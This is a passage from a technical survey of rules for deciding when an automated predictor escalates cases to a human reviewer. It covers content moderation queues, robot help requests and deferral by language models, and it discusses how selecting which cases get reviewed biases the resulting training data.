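Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, tested both situations on 45,004 documents from the opioid industry. When a person makes the final decision on each document, Cormack and Grossman rank the documents by likely relevance. When the software decides, they train it on reviewers' verdicts for a weighted random sample of 2,000 documents. The resulting classifier agreed with an expert slightly more than the reviewers who had trained it did. The expert and the classifier agreed on 36% of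 the documents that at least one of them called relevant, compared with 32% for the expert and the reviewers. The expert found only 73 relevant documents in the test sample, so the difference could be due to chance.

In medical screening, too, researchers who want a good classifier tend to choose cases differently from lawyers who want to find documents. *Bag of concepts can enhance other text representations for medical systematic review screening* (2026) uses uncertainty sampling because it gave the best classification results in earlier simulations. An overseer's situation is closer to this than to the 2014 study, since the predictor decides 98% of the platform's posts alone.

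### Robots that ask for help

A robot that learns from a person has to decide when to hand over control. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) uses separate signals for improving the predictor and preventing errors. *Novelty* is the disagreement among five networks trained on the person's past actions, so it resembles a committee's estimate of how much there is to learn. *Risk* is one minus the robot's estimated chance of completing the task, so it is closer to immediate value. The robot asks for help if either signal exceeds its threshold.

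A familiar situation can still carry a high risk of failure. When a robot lowers a ring over a cylinder, it may have encountered the position many times and its five networks may agree on the next movement, but a small mistake ruins the attempt.

The person sets a budget, such as asking for help in 1% of time steps, and the system sets the novelty and risk thresholds so that 1% of past situations exceeded each one. In the ring task, novelty triggered a request in 1.15% of steps and risk in 0.79%, which together came to nearly twice the budget. An overseer who can review 20 of 1,000 posts would have to divide that 2% between the two signals, or as many as 40 posts could be flagged.

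Hoque and colleagues removed each signal in turn and trained simulated robots on the ring task and on stacking blocks. The last column counts the person's actions on the ring task during this training, excluding those in the initial demonstrations.

| Signals used | Ring task, robot alone | Ring task, help available | Block stacking, robot alone | Human actions, ring task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty and risk | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 52 of 100 | 4,153 |
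| Risk only | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 | 8 of 100 | 2,555 |
| Novelty only | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 | 31 of 100 | 936 |

The robot did best on every measure with both the novelty and risk signals, but it also received much more help. With both signals, the person took over 84 times and performed about 49 actions each time. With novelty alone, the person took over 87 times but performed only about 11, because the risk signal also determines when the robot takes back control. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the benefit of choosing better moments from the benefit of longer help. A fair test for an overseer would hold the total hours of deliberation fixed.

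*Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) did fix the amount of human data in each round of training. A separate model estimates the robot's progress on the task from camera images, and a person takes over when progress falls or stalls, regardless of novelty or predicted risk. On four tasks with a real robot arm, the average success rate without help rose from 49% to 64% after two rounds. With ThriftyDAgger, it rose from 49% to 53%, partly because many requests for help came during attempts that were going to succeed. Each figure for a single task comes from only 20 attempts, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

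Here, a signal that detects only trouble in the current attempt also picked useful training examples. This makes sense for a robot that repeats the same task, because a grasp that fails once will probably fail again. But the method can't act until something goes wrong, which is acceptable when a robot drops a block but not when a post exposes a witness.

### When one case serves both aims

The same cases serve both aims when they are common, errors on them are serious, and the doubt about them can be reduced. The posts about the heart drug meet all three conditions. The witness post is uncommon, a mistake on a slogan post is not serious, and the doubt about posts with unseen details cannot be reduced.

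Suppose a wrong decision on a slogan post counted as a loss of 3 instead of 1. Reviewing one would then have an immediate value of 1.5, more than reviewing a post with unseen details. A ranking by immediate value would put a slogan post sixth, right after the one-off cases, and the overseer's verdict on it would settle the rule even though the ranking ignored learning value. The platform would still have to update the ranking after that verdict. If it ranked the posts only once, in the morning, 15 reviews would go to slogan posts, 14 of them wasted, and the day's loss would be 100 instead of 86.

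A small difference in the harm an error does can determine whether preventing errors and improving the predictor call for different cases. If the harm of an error on a slogan post is 1.9, reviewing the post has an immediate value of 0.95, just below the cut-off of 1. The overseer never reviews one, and the platform's daily loss is 465. If the harm is 2.1, the overseer reviews one on the first day, and the daily loss is 85 from the second day on. A platform can rarely estimate harm that precisely, so ranking by immediate value alone may settle a common question or leave it open indefinitely because of a small error in the estimate.

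## Can one escalation rule serve both aims?

Ranking by immediate value went wrong in the previous section because it left out the other 399 slogan posts. A rule that counts them would review one slogan post on the first day, whether an error on such a post does 1.9 units of harm or 2.1. Adding learning value to immediate value is simple in theory, but learning value is hard to estimate, and several newer rules avoid estimating it.

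### One total cost

Kapoor, Horvitz and Basu (2007), in *Selective Supervision*, put errors and labels on the same bill, in dollars:

total cost = expected loss on labelled cases + expected loss on unlabelled cases + price of the labels

The value of a label is the amount by which it lowers that total:

value of a label = expected loss without it − expected loss with it − its price

Much like Roy and McCallum's method, the system estimates this value by trying out each possible label in advance. It buys the label with the highest value and stops when no label is worth its price.

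In this formula the classifier also has to classify the labelled cases, so some loss may remain on them. On the platform, however, the head of policy's verdict decides each reviewed post, so the loss on that post falls to zero. The value of a label is therefore its immediate value plus its learning value, minus the cost of the review. Before subtracting that cost, a slogan post scores 200, a one-off post 10 and a post with unseen details 1. Reviewing the highest-scoring post first and updating the scores after each verdict gives the best of the four selections in the previous section.

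Kapoor and colleagues tested the rule on 207 voice messages that one person had received over eight months. A label cost one cent per second of the message, and a wrong classification cost $10. Each method started with one labelled message per class and chose 20 more. In classifying whether the caller was personally close to the recipient, the rule reached 73% accuracy at a total cost of about $519, compared with 68% and $635 for random choice. It also did better than uncertainty sampling. In identifying urgent messages, the rule and random choice both reached 53% accuracy. Errors made up nearly all of the $519, since misclassifying 27% of the 185 unlabelled messages costs about $500. The test therefore shows that the rule found informative messages, but it is weak evidence of how well the rule weighs the cost of a label against the cost of an error.

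To use the rule, a platform needs figures for the harm of each kind of error, the value of the overseer's time in the same units, the chance of each verdict, the effect of each verdict on the other forecasts, and the number of later cases. Kapoor and colleagues don't have to estimate the last figure because they assume a closed collection, in which the system can see every case it will ever have to classify.

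Their shortcut for the loss on an unlabelled case can mislead when errors differ in harm. If *p* is the chance of one answer and *a* and *b* are the losses from the two possible errors, the shortcut is

(*a* + *b*) × *p* × (1 − *p*)

This is the expected loss of a system that picks its answer at random, in proportion to its forecast. If wrongly removing the post about the protected witness would lose only 1, the shortcut gives 9.1, whereas removing the post as a precaution has an expected loss of 0.9. An overseer should use the smaller figure, because the larger one would make the rule overvalue the review.

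The rule also looks only one label ahead. The previous section described a rarer slogan whose exceptions take 12 verdicts to learn. If the first verdict alone improves no forecast, its learning value is zero, and the rule never starts collecting them. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can stop while a larger set of labels would still lower the total.

### Facts about this case, or better training data

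Kapoor and Horvitz (2009), in *Breaking Boundaries*, widened the choice. A doctor who is unsure about a patient can order another test, or can fill gaps in the records of earlier patients and so improve the diagnostic model. The second option may spare the patient a painful test. Their rule ranks both kinds of information by the same ratio:

(uncertainty about the diagnosis now − expected uncertainty afterwards) / cost of the information

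A system that could use both sources made more accurate diagnoses at lower cost than systems that could use only one. This held on artificial data and in two real applications.

An overseer has a similar choice, since asking two users about their private history might settle a post with less effort than a full review. But the ratio leaves out the harm of an error, so a doubtful post about a football chant would rank the same as an equally doubtful one about a heart drug. The system also gathers only facts that bear on the present case, whereas an escalation gets the answer itself.

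In Attenberg and Provost's *Online Active Inference and Learning*, the system does buy the answer. Their classifier keeps advertisements off objectionable web pages. A few pages account for a large share of all views, and a person's label for a page serves every later view of it. The expected benefit of a label is

expected number of views × expected loss per view − price of the label

Future pages are unknown, so the system estimates the spread of benefits from the stream so far and sets a threshold that should use up the period's budget. On eight classification problems from a real advertising stream, this substantially reduced the cost of errors. Attenberg and Provost also argue that the chosen pages make good training examples, and offer some initial evidence.

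The formula suits exact repeats, such as one image that 400 users post. The slogan posts are 400 different texts, so the formula would count each one once, with a benefit of 0.5. If the platform treats them as repeats, the benefit becomes 400 × 0.5 = 200, which is right. Treating the 95 posts with unseen details as repeats would give 95 × 1 = 95, which is wrong because each needs its own verdict. The formula therefore helps only if the platform already knows which posts share an answer.

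### The queue as a price

On a live platform, posts arrive one at a time, reviews take time, and the system learns the right answer only for posts that somebody reviews. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) models all three features. At most one new post arrives in each short period. The system decides whether to leave it up for now, whether to add it to the review queue, and which waiting post the reviewer should take next.

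Each post has a type that the system can see, such as text or video, and an amount of harm per period that only a reviewer can find out. The amount is negative for a healthy post, because removing it would be a loss. A post also has a lifetime, the number of periods in which people view it. If nobody reviews the post, the system takes whichever act is better for posts of that type on average:

loss of an unreviewed post = lifetime × the smaller of (average loss per period from keeping such posts, average loss per period from removing them)

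Suppose half of all texts do one unit of harm per period, the other half do one unit of good, and each text stays up for 10,000 periods unless removed. Without review, keeping or removing a text is wrong half the time, so the average loss is 5,000 units per text. If 95% of videos do one unit of harm per period, the other 5% do one unit of good, and each video stays up for 1,000 periods unless removed, then removing every video loses an average of 50 units per video.

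This loss is the immediate value of a review, and the queue supplies the price. The system admits a post if

β × loss of the unreviewed post ≥ number of posts of the same type already waiting

The constant β is one divided by the square root of (number of types × longest lifetime), or about 0.007 with the figures above. A text enters the queue if at most 35 texts are waiting, and a video enters only if no other video is waiting. A rush of posts lengthens the queue and so raises the threshold for entry, without anyone forecasting the rush. When the reviewer is free, the system picks from the longest queue, adjusting for types that take longer to review.

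Escalation rules that ignore the queue perform poorly. Suppose a post arrives every period and the reviewer finishes one every two periods. A system that never sends posts for review suffers twice the unavoidable loss, while one that sends every post builds a queue so long that most posts expire before their turn. Average regret is the extra loss compared with an idealised rule that knows each type's average harm and reviews without delay. In both cases, it grows in proportion to the lifetime of posts. If the rule instead requires a stronger reason to escalate as the queue grows, average regret grows no faster than the square root of that lifetime.

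Lykouris and Weng also simulated 500,000 periods in which the number of reviewers dropped from nine to two for 1,000 of every 5,000 periods. Their rule's regret stayed close to zero. Rules that ignored the queue, including one that was given the ideal share of each type to admit in every period, did much worse.

### Why optimism about a type is not enough

The rule above assumes that the average harm of each type is known. When it isn't, a common remedy, called optimism, is to calculate the range of losses that fit the verdicts so far and use the top of that range as the value of a review. A type with few verdicts has a wide range, so it looks worth reviewing until new verdicts narrow the range.

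Lykouris and Weng prove that this remedy can fail completely. In their counterexample, texts are long-lived and half of them are harmful, while videos are short-lived and 95% of them are harmful. The videos start to arrive only after a queue of texts has built up. Over *T* periods, the chance that a reviewer ever sees a video is at most 2/*T*.

Their simulation of a similar case, run for 100,000 periods with the lifetimes given above, shows how this happens. At the most optimistic guess, reviewing a video avoids a loss of 1,000, so the system admits videos until eight are waiting. It admits texts until more than 35 are waiting, and texts arrive faster than the reviewer can clear them. The text queue is always longer, and the reviewer always takes a text. With no verdicts on videos, the system's estimate of their average harm stays at zero, so it leaves them all up. Each video loses 950 on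 average, when removing it would have lost 50.

Optimism overstates what reviewing a video would save on that video. But a verdict is useful mainly because it shows the system how to treat the other videos, about 38,000 of which arrive during the simulation. A few dozen verdicts would save 900 on almost every one of them, and even a generous estimate for a single video leaves out that saving.

Lykouris and Weng then varied the lifetime of videos. As the lifetime increased, the extra loss from optimism first grew, because each harmful video stayed up for longer. It later shrank towards zero, because videos became worth reviewing even without the value of learning from them, and the system learned from those reviews anyway.

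### A reserved place for learning

Their solution is a second queue with room for one post, which the reviewer always takes first. A post enters if this queue is empty and the verdicts so far leave open whether posts of its type do more harm than good. Once the range of plausible averages for a type lies clearly on one side of zero, posts of that type stop entering. By Lykouris and Weng's formula, reaching that point for the simulated videos takes roughly 80 verdicts, and the reviewer can give about 50,000 during the run. In the simulation, the second queue revealed early that videos were harmful, and regret was lower than under optimism alone.

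The test for entry doesn't separate reducible from irreducible uncertainty very well. The average harm of the simulated texts is exactly zero, so no number of verdicts will show it to be positive or negative. The rule has a tolerance for such cases, but reaching it with these settings would take more than a million verdicts on texts. Texts therefore keep entering the reserved place throughout the run. That does little damage here, because texts are also the posts most worth reviewing for their own sake.

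A platform could copy the idea without estimating a learning value by reserving one of its 20 daily reviews for the first post to arrive from any group whose verdict is still open. In the invented example, 500 posts a day qualify: 400 with the slogan, 95 with unseen details and the five one-off posts. The reserved review therefore has an 80% chance each day of going to a slogan post. Under this rule, the expected loss over 30 days is about 2,600, compared with 2,551 for the best selection and 8,550 for ranking by immediate value alone.

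The result is this good because most of the open posts carry the slogan. The reserved place is assigned without regard to how common a type is, so a question about a rarer type would wait longer. If only 20 posts a day used the slogan, one of them would get the reserved review every six days on average. The platform must also be able to recognise the slogan posts as a type. Lykouris and Weng have a version for platforms with very many types. It estimates each type's harm from its features, so a verdict on one type also informs the estimates for similar ones.

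### Pessimism about the model

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that answers questions and can pass them to a busy expert. The model answers each question 20 times, and the system takes the most common answer. The system sorts questions into 21 confidence levels by how many answers agree, from 0 to 20. It can learn how accurate the model is at each level only from the questions it defers.

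It defers a question if

pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy at this level < threshold for the current queue

The threshold depends on penalties available to the system. In the experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. If the expert were always free, a review would be worthwhile whenever the model's accuracy was below 75%. When questions are waiting, one more deferral also delays the questions behind it, so the threshold falls as the queue grows. The queue holds at most eight waiting questions.

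The pessimistic estimate is the lowest accuracy reasonably compatible with the verdicts so far. In a run of 100,000 rounds, nine correct answers out of ten give an estimate of about 15%, and 90 out of 100 give about 68%. At a level where the model is right 90% of the time, the estimate takes about 190 verdicts to pass 75%. With no verdicts, the estimate is zero, so the system begins by asking for them. When the queue is long and the threshold is low, the system accepts answers on weaker evidence.

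Saketos and colleagues measure this rule's regret against the best policy that knows the accuracy at every level and faces the same queue. They prove that regret grows roughly with the square root of the product of the number of levels and the number of rounds, and that no rule can do much better in the worst case. If no level's accuracy lies very close to a threshold, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

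The experiment compared several rules over 100,000 rounds, with an expert who could handle 35 of every 100 questions. The table gives the average regret with Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

| Rule | School maths | Competition maths | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic estimate | 100 | 424 | 100 |
| Less cautious pessimistic estimate | 35 | 108 | 40 |
| The same, ignoring the queue | 71 | 4,985 | 5,248 |
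| Simple average of the verdicts ("greedy") | 426 | 1,057 | 2,237 |
| Stated confidence taken at face value | 256 | 232 | 2,579 |

The greedy rule differs from the pessimistic one only in using the observed accuracy. If the first verdict at some level is that the model was right, the observed accuracy is 100%, and the system stops deferring questions from that level. Unless other questions from that level are already in the queue, no further verdict arrives to correct the estimate. A model that is right 40% of the time would have a 40% chance of being trusted permanently after its first verdict.

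Results for individual runs support this explanation. In all nine combinations of model and dataset, greedy runs that deferred less had more regret, with correlations between −0.85 and −0.95. On competition maths with the smallest model, regret over 100 greedy runs ranged from 11 to 10,658. The luckiest run had less regret than the best pessimistic rule, which averaged 115. But a platform gets only one run, and it can't tell from its own data whether that run is going well, because it would need the missing verdicts to know.

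On the medical questions, agreement between the model's answers is a poor guide to whether they are right. Accuracy hardly varies with the number of matching answers until all 20 match, and even then Qwen3-4B is right only 79% of the time. Taking the confidence at face value produced 64 times the regret of the best learning rule with this model, and 20 times with a smaller one. In absolute terms, a regret of 2,579 is equivalent to about 2.6 extra wrong answers per 100 questions. On competition maths, where the confidence was more informative, taking it at face value did better than the cautious rule that the proofs cover, but worse than the less cautious one.

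Pessimism about the model and optimism about a review are equivalent in that both send unfamiliar cases to the expert. Yet pessimism works for Saketos and colleagues, while optimism fails for Lykouris and Weng, because the two systems use verdicts differently. Saketos and colleagues' language model never changes, so a verdict can show only when to trust its answers. If a review wouldn't be worthwhile even on the most pessimistic estimate, no verdict could change what the system does. In Lykouris and Weng's model, a verdict also changes how the system handles later posts without review. An overseer's verdicts likewise train the predictor, so the overseer needs something like the reserved place.

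Confidence levels also don't show what the predictor could learn. On the platform, the slogan posts and the posts with unseen details would have the same confidence level. Verdicts would confirm that forecasts at this level are right half the time, but the system would keep escalating both kinds of post without learning what the slogan means. The one-off posts would share a level with every other post at 90%, and this version of the rule treats all errors as equally harmful.

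### Answering only where verdicts have settled the matter

Another way to avoid estimating learning value is for the system to act alone only when past verdicts imply the answer. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Proutiere and colleagues, 2026) represents each case as a list of *d* numbers, such as those a language model computes from a text, and treats the list as a point in *d*-dimensional space. For each verdict, the system keeps the *convex hull* of the cases to which the expert gave that verdict, which is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. If a new case lies inside one of the hulls, the system gives that hull's verdict. Otherwise it asks the expert.

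The hostility scores from the section on committees give a one-dimensional example. Suppose the head of policy has left up posts at 0.1 and 0.3 and removed posts at 0.7 and 0.9. The system then leaves up everything between 0.1 and 0.3, removes everything between 0.7 and 0.9, and asks about the rest. It would ask about a post at 0.05, although every possible threshold in the committee would leave that post up.

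If the true region for each verdict has no dents and the expert is always right, the system never makes a mistake. Each question prevents a possible error and also enlarges a hull, so a single rule serves both aims without weighing one against the other. In one dimension, Réveillard and colleagues prove that the expected number of questions over *T* cases is at most

2 × (number of possible verdicts) × ln(*T* + 1)

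With two verdicts, that is about 28 questions for the first 1,000 posts and 41 for the first 30,000. No rule can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

The guarantee weakens quickly as dimensions are added. The bound grows with the *d*-th power of ln *T*, and it becomes informative only when the number of cases is at least exponential in *d*. With ten dimensions, that means about 22,000 posts (*e*¹⁰), or three weeks on the platform. With 20, it means 485 million posts (*e*²⁰), or about 1,300 years. The text representations that Réveillard and colleagues tested have between 784 and 4,096 dimensions. With 4,096, a hull has no volume until it contains about 4,100 cases. At 20 reviews a day, collecting that many would take more than 200 days. During that time the system would escalate essentially every new post, and the head of policy could review only 2% of them.

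A second version therefore also guesses when a case is much closer to one hull than to any other. A setting between 0 and 1 determines how much closer it must be. At 0 the system never guesses outside a hull, and at 1 it stops asking as soon as every verdict has an example. In a test on Quora questions, in 1,103 groups that could each share an answer, this version had lower regret than the three alternatives. But Réveillard and colleagues picked the best setting after seeing the results, and they have no proof for this version. The best settings were high, and with only a few questions per group in thousands of dimensions, almost all the guesses must have been outside the hulls, where they aren't guaranteed to be right.

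### What the rules take for granted

| Rule | Harm of errors | What must stay the same | How a verdict carries over to other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost (Kapoor and colleagues) | Known in advance | The collection of cases | Through the classifier |
| Queue with a reserved place (Lykouris and Weng) | The reviewer measures it | The harm distribution of each type | To posts of the same type |
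| Pessimistic estimate (Saketos and colleagues) | Known, and equal for all errors | The model's accuracy at each level | To the trust in one confidence level |
| Strict hull rule (Réveillard and colleagues) | Not needed for the decision | The region for each verdict | To every case inside the hull |

The easiest of these assumptions to relax is that the value of deliberation time is known. An overseer with 20 reviews a day may not know what an hour of deliberation is worth, but can use the length of the queue instead, as Lykouris and Weng do. A substitute for the harm of an error is harder to find. In their model, the reviewer reports exactly how harmful each post is, while the head of policy may say only "remove" or "leave up". The strict hull rule avoids the problem by sending every unsettled case for review, however trivial, but a small review budget doesn't allow that.

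All four rules assume that the expert is right, but an occasional mistake does more damage to some of them than to others. Suppose the head of policy would on reflection remove every post with a hostility score above 0.5, but after a hasty review leaves one up at 0.65. The hull for "leave up" then stretches from 0.1 to 0.65. The system leaves up every later post between 0.5 and 0.65, and because it never sends the expert cases inside a hull, the mistake goes uncorrected. The same mistake would barely change an average over 190 verdicts. Even if the expert never erred, the hull rule would fail on posts with details the system can't see, because posts that look the same to the system can need opposite verdicts.

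All three stream rules handle change over time poorly, because they request fewer reviews of a kind of case once they have settled it. Suppose the slogan is a harmless football chant until rival fans start using it to threaten people. The strict hull rule would already have stopped sending most slogan posts for review. The pessimistic rule would no longer defer questions from a level it treated as reliable, unless the queue was unusually short. Lykouris and Weng list changing harm as an open problem. Their rule would admit no more slogan posts to the reserved place, and the main queue would value a review using the old estimate of harm. The system would keep leaving the threats up, and without reviews, no verdict would show that the slogan's meaning had changed.

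## How does choosing the cases bias the training data?

A predictor trained on the overseer's verdicts learns only from cases selected for review. On the invented platform, the head of policy reviews 2% of posts, which differ from the rest in whatever way led the system to pick them. Selection caused the problem with the slogan that turned into a threat, because the verdicts stopped once the question looked settled. But the choice of cases can distort what the predictor learns even if nothing changes over time, and testing it on the same verdicts won't reveal this.

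### Too many hard cases

A rule that selects doubtful cases produces an unusually hard sample for the predictor. Once the head of policy has ruled on the slogan, the 20 daily reviews go to the five one-off posts and 15 of the posts with unseen details. On average, the predictor gets eight of those 20 posts wrong (40%), compared with about 45 of the other 980 (just under 5%).

The difference can badly mislead a model that corrects fast judgments. Suppose moderators give a fast judgment on every post, and a model learns how likely the head of policy would be to reverse it after deliberation. The platform escalates a tenth of the posts. Deliberation reverses 40% of the fast judgments on those posts, and would reverse 5% of the rest. The true rate is then

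10% × 40% + 90% × 5% = 8.5%

A model trained only on the escalated posts learns a reversal rate of 40%. For every 900 posts that the platform doesn't escalate, the model predicts 360 reversals, but deliberation would produce 45.

This can lead the system to overrule moderators who are right. Suppose a moderator decides to leave a post up, and the loss is 3 for wrongly leaving it up and 1 for wrongly removing it. If the true chance of reversal is 5%, the expected loss is 0.15 for leaving the post up and 0.95 for removing it. But if the system estimates the chance at 40%, it calculates expected losses of 1.2 and 0.6. It therefore removes the post, which raises the true expected loss from 0.15 to 0.95.

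Giving the model more information about each post doesn't necessarily help. If all the escalated posts contain slang, the model can't learn from the verdicts that fast judgments are more reliable on posts without slang. With enough verdicts on both kinds, it could learn a separate rate for each, and the surplus of hard cases would do much less harm. A surplus can even be useful. *Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss* (2018) notes that uncertainty sampling sometimes gives a lower error rate than training on all the data.

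A calibration check that uses only escalated posts has the same flaw. The table shows such a check for four models that forecast how often deliberation would reverse a fast judgment.

| Forecast for escalated posts | Forecast for the rest | Error found on escalated posts | Average error over all posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | None | 31.5 points too high |
| 40% | 5% | None | None |
| 40% | 0% | None | 4.5 points too low |
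| 8.5% | 8.5% | 31.5 points too low | None |

The first three models pass, although only the second is right about both groups. The fourth fails even though its forecasts are calibrated over all posts. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the general problem that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision process the system is supposed to improve. Recommender systems have this problem too, because users give feedback only on the items they are shown. According to *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), adding that feedback to the training data makes the data less representative, and adding it to the test data makes the evaluation less reliable.

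### Cases that nobody asks about

If a learner sends the overseer only the cases it is uncertain about, the overseer may never see some kinds of case on which the learner is confident. The learner can then become "confidently wrong" about them, as *D-CALM* (2023) puts it.

*Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) gives an example in which this continues forever. The example has four groups of cases on a line, such as posts ordered by hostility score. The second group might be politely worded threats.

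| Group | Share of posts | Considered verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest scores | 45% | Leave up |
| Second | 5% | Remove |
| Third | 5% | Leave up the lower half, remove the upper half |
| Highest scores | 45% | Remove |

The predictor has to use a single threshold and remove everything above it. The best threshold lies between the first two groups and gets only the lower half of the third group wrong, which is 2.5% of posts. The learner has to find this threshold, starting with verdicts on a few random posts. If it starts with five, there is a 59% chance that they all come from the two large groups. When they do, it puts its threshold somewhere in the third group and repeatedly requests a verdict on the post nearest the threshold, which is always in the third group too. The threshold settles in the middle of that group, and the predictor gets the whole second group wrong, or 5% of posts.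 More verdicts don't help, because none of them concerns a polite threat.

The learner goes wrong because it keeps only its best guess. In *Two faces of active learning*, Dasgupta explains that a learner avoids this error if it keeps every threshold that fits the verdicts about as well as the best one. After the first few verdicts, those include all the thresholds between the two large groups. These thresholds classify the polite threats differently, so the learner asks about them. But like a committee, this learner doesn't ask about posts that all the remaining rules classify the same way, such as the reclaimed insult.

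Dasgupta and Hsu propose a different remedy. Their learner sorts the cases into clusters, samples random cases from each for human verdicts, and samples less from a cluster once nearly all its verdicts agree. This can still waste verdicts on irreducible uncertainty. One of their examples has two clusters of equal size. In the first, 5% of cases go against the majority, and splitting the cluster further might eliminate those errors. In the second, half the cases go each way and no further division helps. The learner samples about ten times as many cases from the second cluster, so it does worse than random selection.

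Some evidence suggests that uncertainty sampling misses regions of real data. Van Tulder and Loog (2022), in *On the reusability of samples in active learning*, found that it did much worse than random selection on a dataset about mushrooms, and suggest that it may have ignored part of the data entirely. The developers of a tool that ranks job applicants' CVs have stopped using uncertainty sampling. According to their audit, *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026), the tool now rotates its suggestions through four bands of scores and visits each middle band twice as often as the top or bottom one, so a third of the suggestions come from the two extreme bands.

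The platform's routine posts are a missed region of this kind. The predictor gives them a 1% chance of error, so they rank last for immediate value. If the true rate were 5%, they would cause a loss of 25 a day instead of 5, but each would still have an immediate value of only 0.05. Ranking by immediate value would therefore never select one for review, even if it used the true rate. Congestion can also keep a whole type of case out of review, as it did with the videos in Lykouris and Weng's simulation.

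### Choices based on hidden information

In the examples so far, the system picks the cases, so the predictor has access to everything that affects the choice. When people also pick cases, they may use information that the predictor doesn't have.

Suppose 100 posts contain the same sentence, and 20 of them are real threats. Moderators who know the users' history escalate 16 of the threats and four of the 80 jokes. The head of policy judges all 20 escalated posts correctly, and the predictor learns from those verdicts that posts with this sentence should be removed 80% of the time. Of the 80 posts that nobody escalated, only four are threats. If the predictor handles those posts alone, it will remove them all and be wrong about 76. The predictor's inputs are the same for all 100 posts, so weighting the verdicts by those inputs would not correct the 80% estimate.

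This bias is known as the *selective labels* problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) explains it with bail decisions. A court can learn whether a defendant will return only if the judge grants bail. Judges may also respond to things that nobody records, such as a defendant's manner in court. A model trained on released defendants may therefore be wrong about jailed ones, even if their records look the same.

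The paper proposes a method called contraction, which uses the differences between judges to compare a model's decisions with theirs. A lenient judge releases some people whom a strict judge would have jailed, so the lenient judge's cases reveal some of the missing outcomes. A platform could do something similar if some moderators escalate much more than others and posts are assigned to them roughly at random. The method can't recover missing outcomes where every moderator makes the same choice.

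Complete agreement also defeats the usual statistical corrections, which assume that every case had some chance of getting a label. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, give the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. If no judge releases such people, no data can show what they would have done. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore suggest learning from the agreement itself:

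1. Train a model to estimate how likely the experts are to make the decision that reveals the outcome.
2. Where that chance is below a small limit, such as 5%, treat the experts' prediction as the true outcome.
3. Use recorded outcomes for the other cases, and apply the usual corrections to them.

They tested this with data from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using the first report about each of 47,305 children. Whether a child was later placed outside the home is known only for the reports that hotline workers chose to investigate. The method did not change overall performance, probably because there were few reports that the workers were almost certain to reject.

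The researchers then altered the data so that the workers rejected many more reports and were always right to do so. A model trained only on investigated reports now did badly on the rejected ones, which showed only when the test data included them. The new method corrected this failure. But the altered data guaranteed that the workers were right whenever they agreed, so the test shows only that the method can work when this assumption holds. In a later version, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) warn that experts may agree because they share a mistaken belief or a bias, and that the data alone can't rule this out.

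The equivalent on the platform would be to treat the moderators' fast judgments as considered verdicts for any kind of post that they never escalate. In the earlier example, this would put the reversal rate for those posts at 0%, which is much closer to the true 5% than 40% is. But the model would miss all 45 reversals among the 900 posts. Some of those would be posts that mislead every moderator at first glance, which are among the posts that most need considered verdicts.

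### Patients who never get the definitive test

Medical researchers call a similar problem *verification bias*. Doctors can easily give everyone a quick test, but only a slower or riskier one, such as a biopsy, shows for certain who is ill. They mostly give the definitive test to patients whose quick test was positive, so studies that include only patients with a definitive result misjudge the quick test's accuracy.

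For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. Doctors give the definitive test to everyone with a positive quick test and to a tenth of the others.

| Result of the quick test | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, all given the definitive test | 80 | 90 |
| Negative, given the definitive test | 2 | 81 |
| Negative, not given the definitive test | 18 | 729 |

The quick test detects 80% of ill patients and clears 90% of healthy ones. But among patients with a definitive result, it seems to detect 98% of the ill (80 of 82) and to clear only 47% of the healthy (81 of 171).

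On the platform, the escalation rule corresponds to the quick test and deliberation to the definitive one. Suppose the rule escalates 100 of 1,000 posts, and the head of policy reverses the fast judgment on 40 of them. If deliberation would also reverse 45 of the other 900, the rule catches 40 of the 85 fast judgments that need reversing, or 47%. But if only escalated posts receive verdicts, the 45 missed errors are not recorded, and the rule would seem to catch them all.

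Outside information can narrow the range of possible outcomes among untested cases. In *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024) estimated the risk of breast cancer for 54,746 British women aged 45 or under. About 51% had a mammogram within ten years, and 3% of those women received a diagnosis. Based on these figures alone, the rate among the other women could be anything from 0% to 100%. But published statistics show a rate of about 2% for all such women, which implies a rate of about 1% among those not tested.

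Balachandar and colleagues also assume that some characteristics affect who gets a test only through the risk of disease. In simulations, each assumption generally made the estimates more accurate. But the simulated data satisfied the assumptions, and a real overseer would struggle to obtain the equivalent of a national cancer rate. No published statistic gives the share of fast judgments that a particular person would reverse, so the platform would have to estimate it from verdicts on posts that were not chosen for being doubtful.

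### Verdicts that suit only one predictor

Considered verdicts take a lot of work to produce, so a platform will probably keep using them long after it has replaced the predictor that selected the cases. Each predictor selects the cases it is uncertain about. One that reads only text, for instance, might select posts that contain slang but skip posts whose meaning depends on a picture, because it is wrongly confident about them. Its replacement can interpret pictures but has hardly any verdicts on such posts to train on.

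Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, measured how well examples selected by one model work for training another. They used three kinds of text classifier, four datasets and three selection rules: uncertainty sampling, query by committee and BALD. The selected examples gave better results than random ones in 60.9% of comparisons when the same model selected them and trained on them, but in only 37.5% when a different kind of model trained on them.

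The loss was sometimes large. A classifier that sorted customer reviews into positive and negative reached 74.1% accuracy when trained on random reviews and 74.9% when a committee of classifiers of the same kind selected them. It reached only 65.2% when a committee of another kind selected the same number of reviews.

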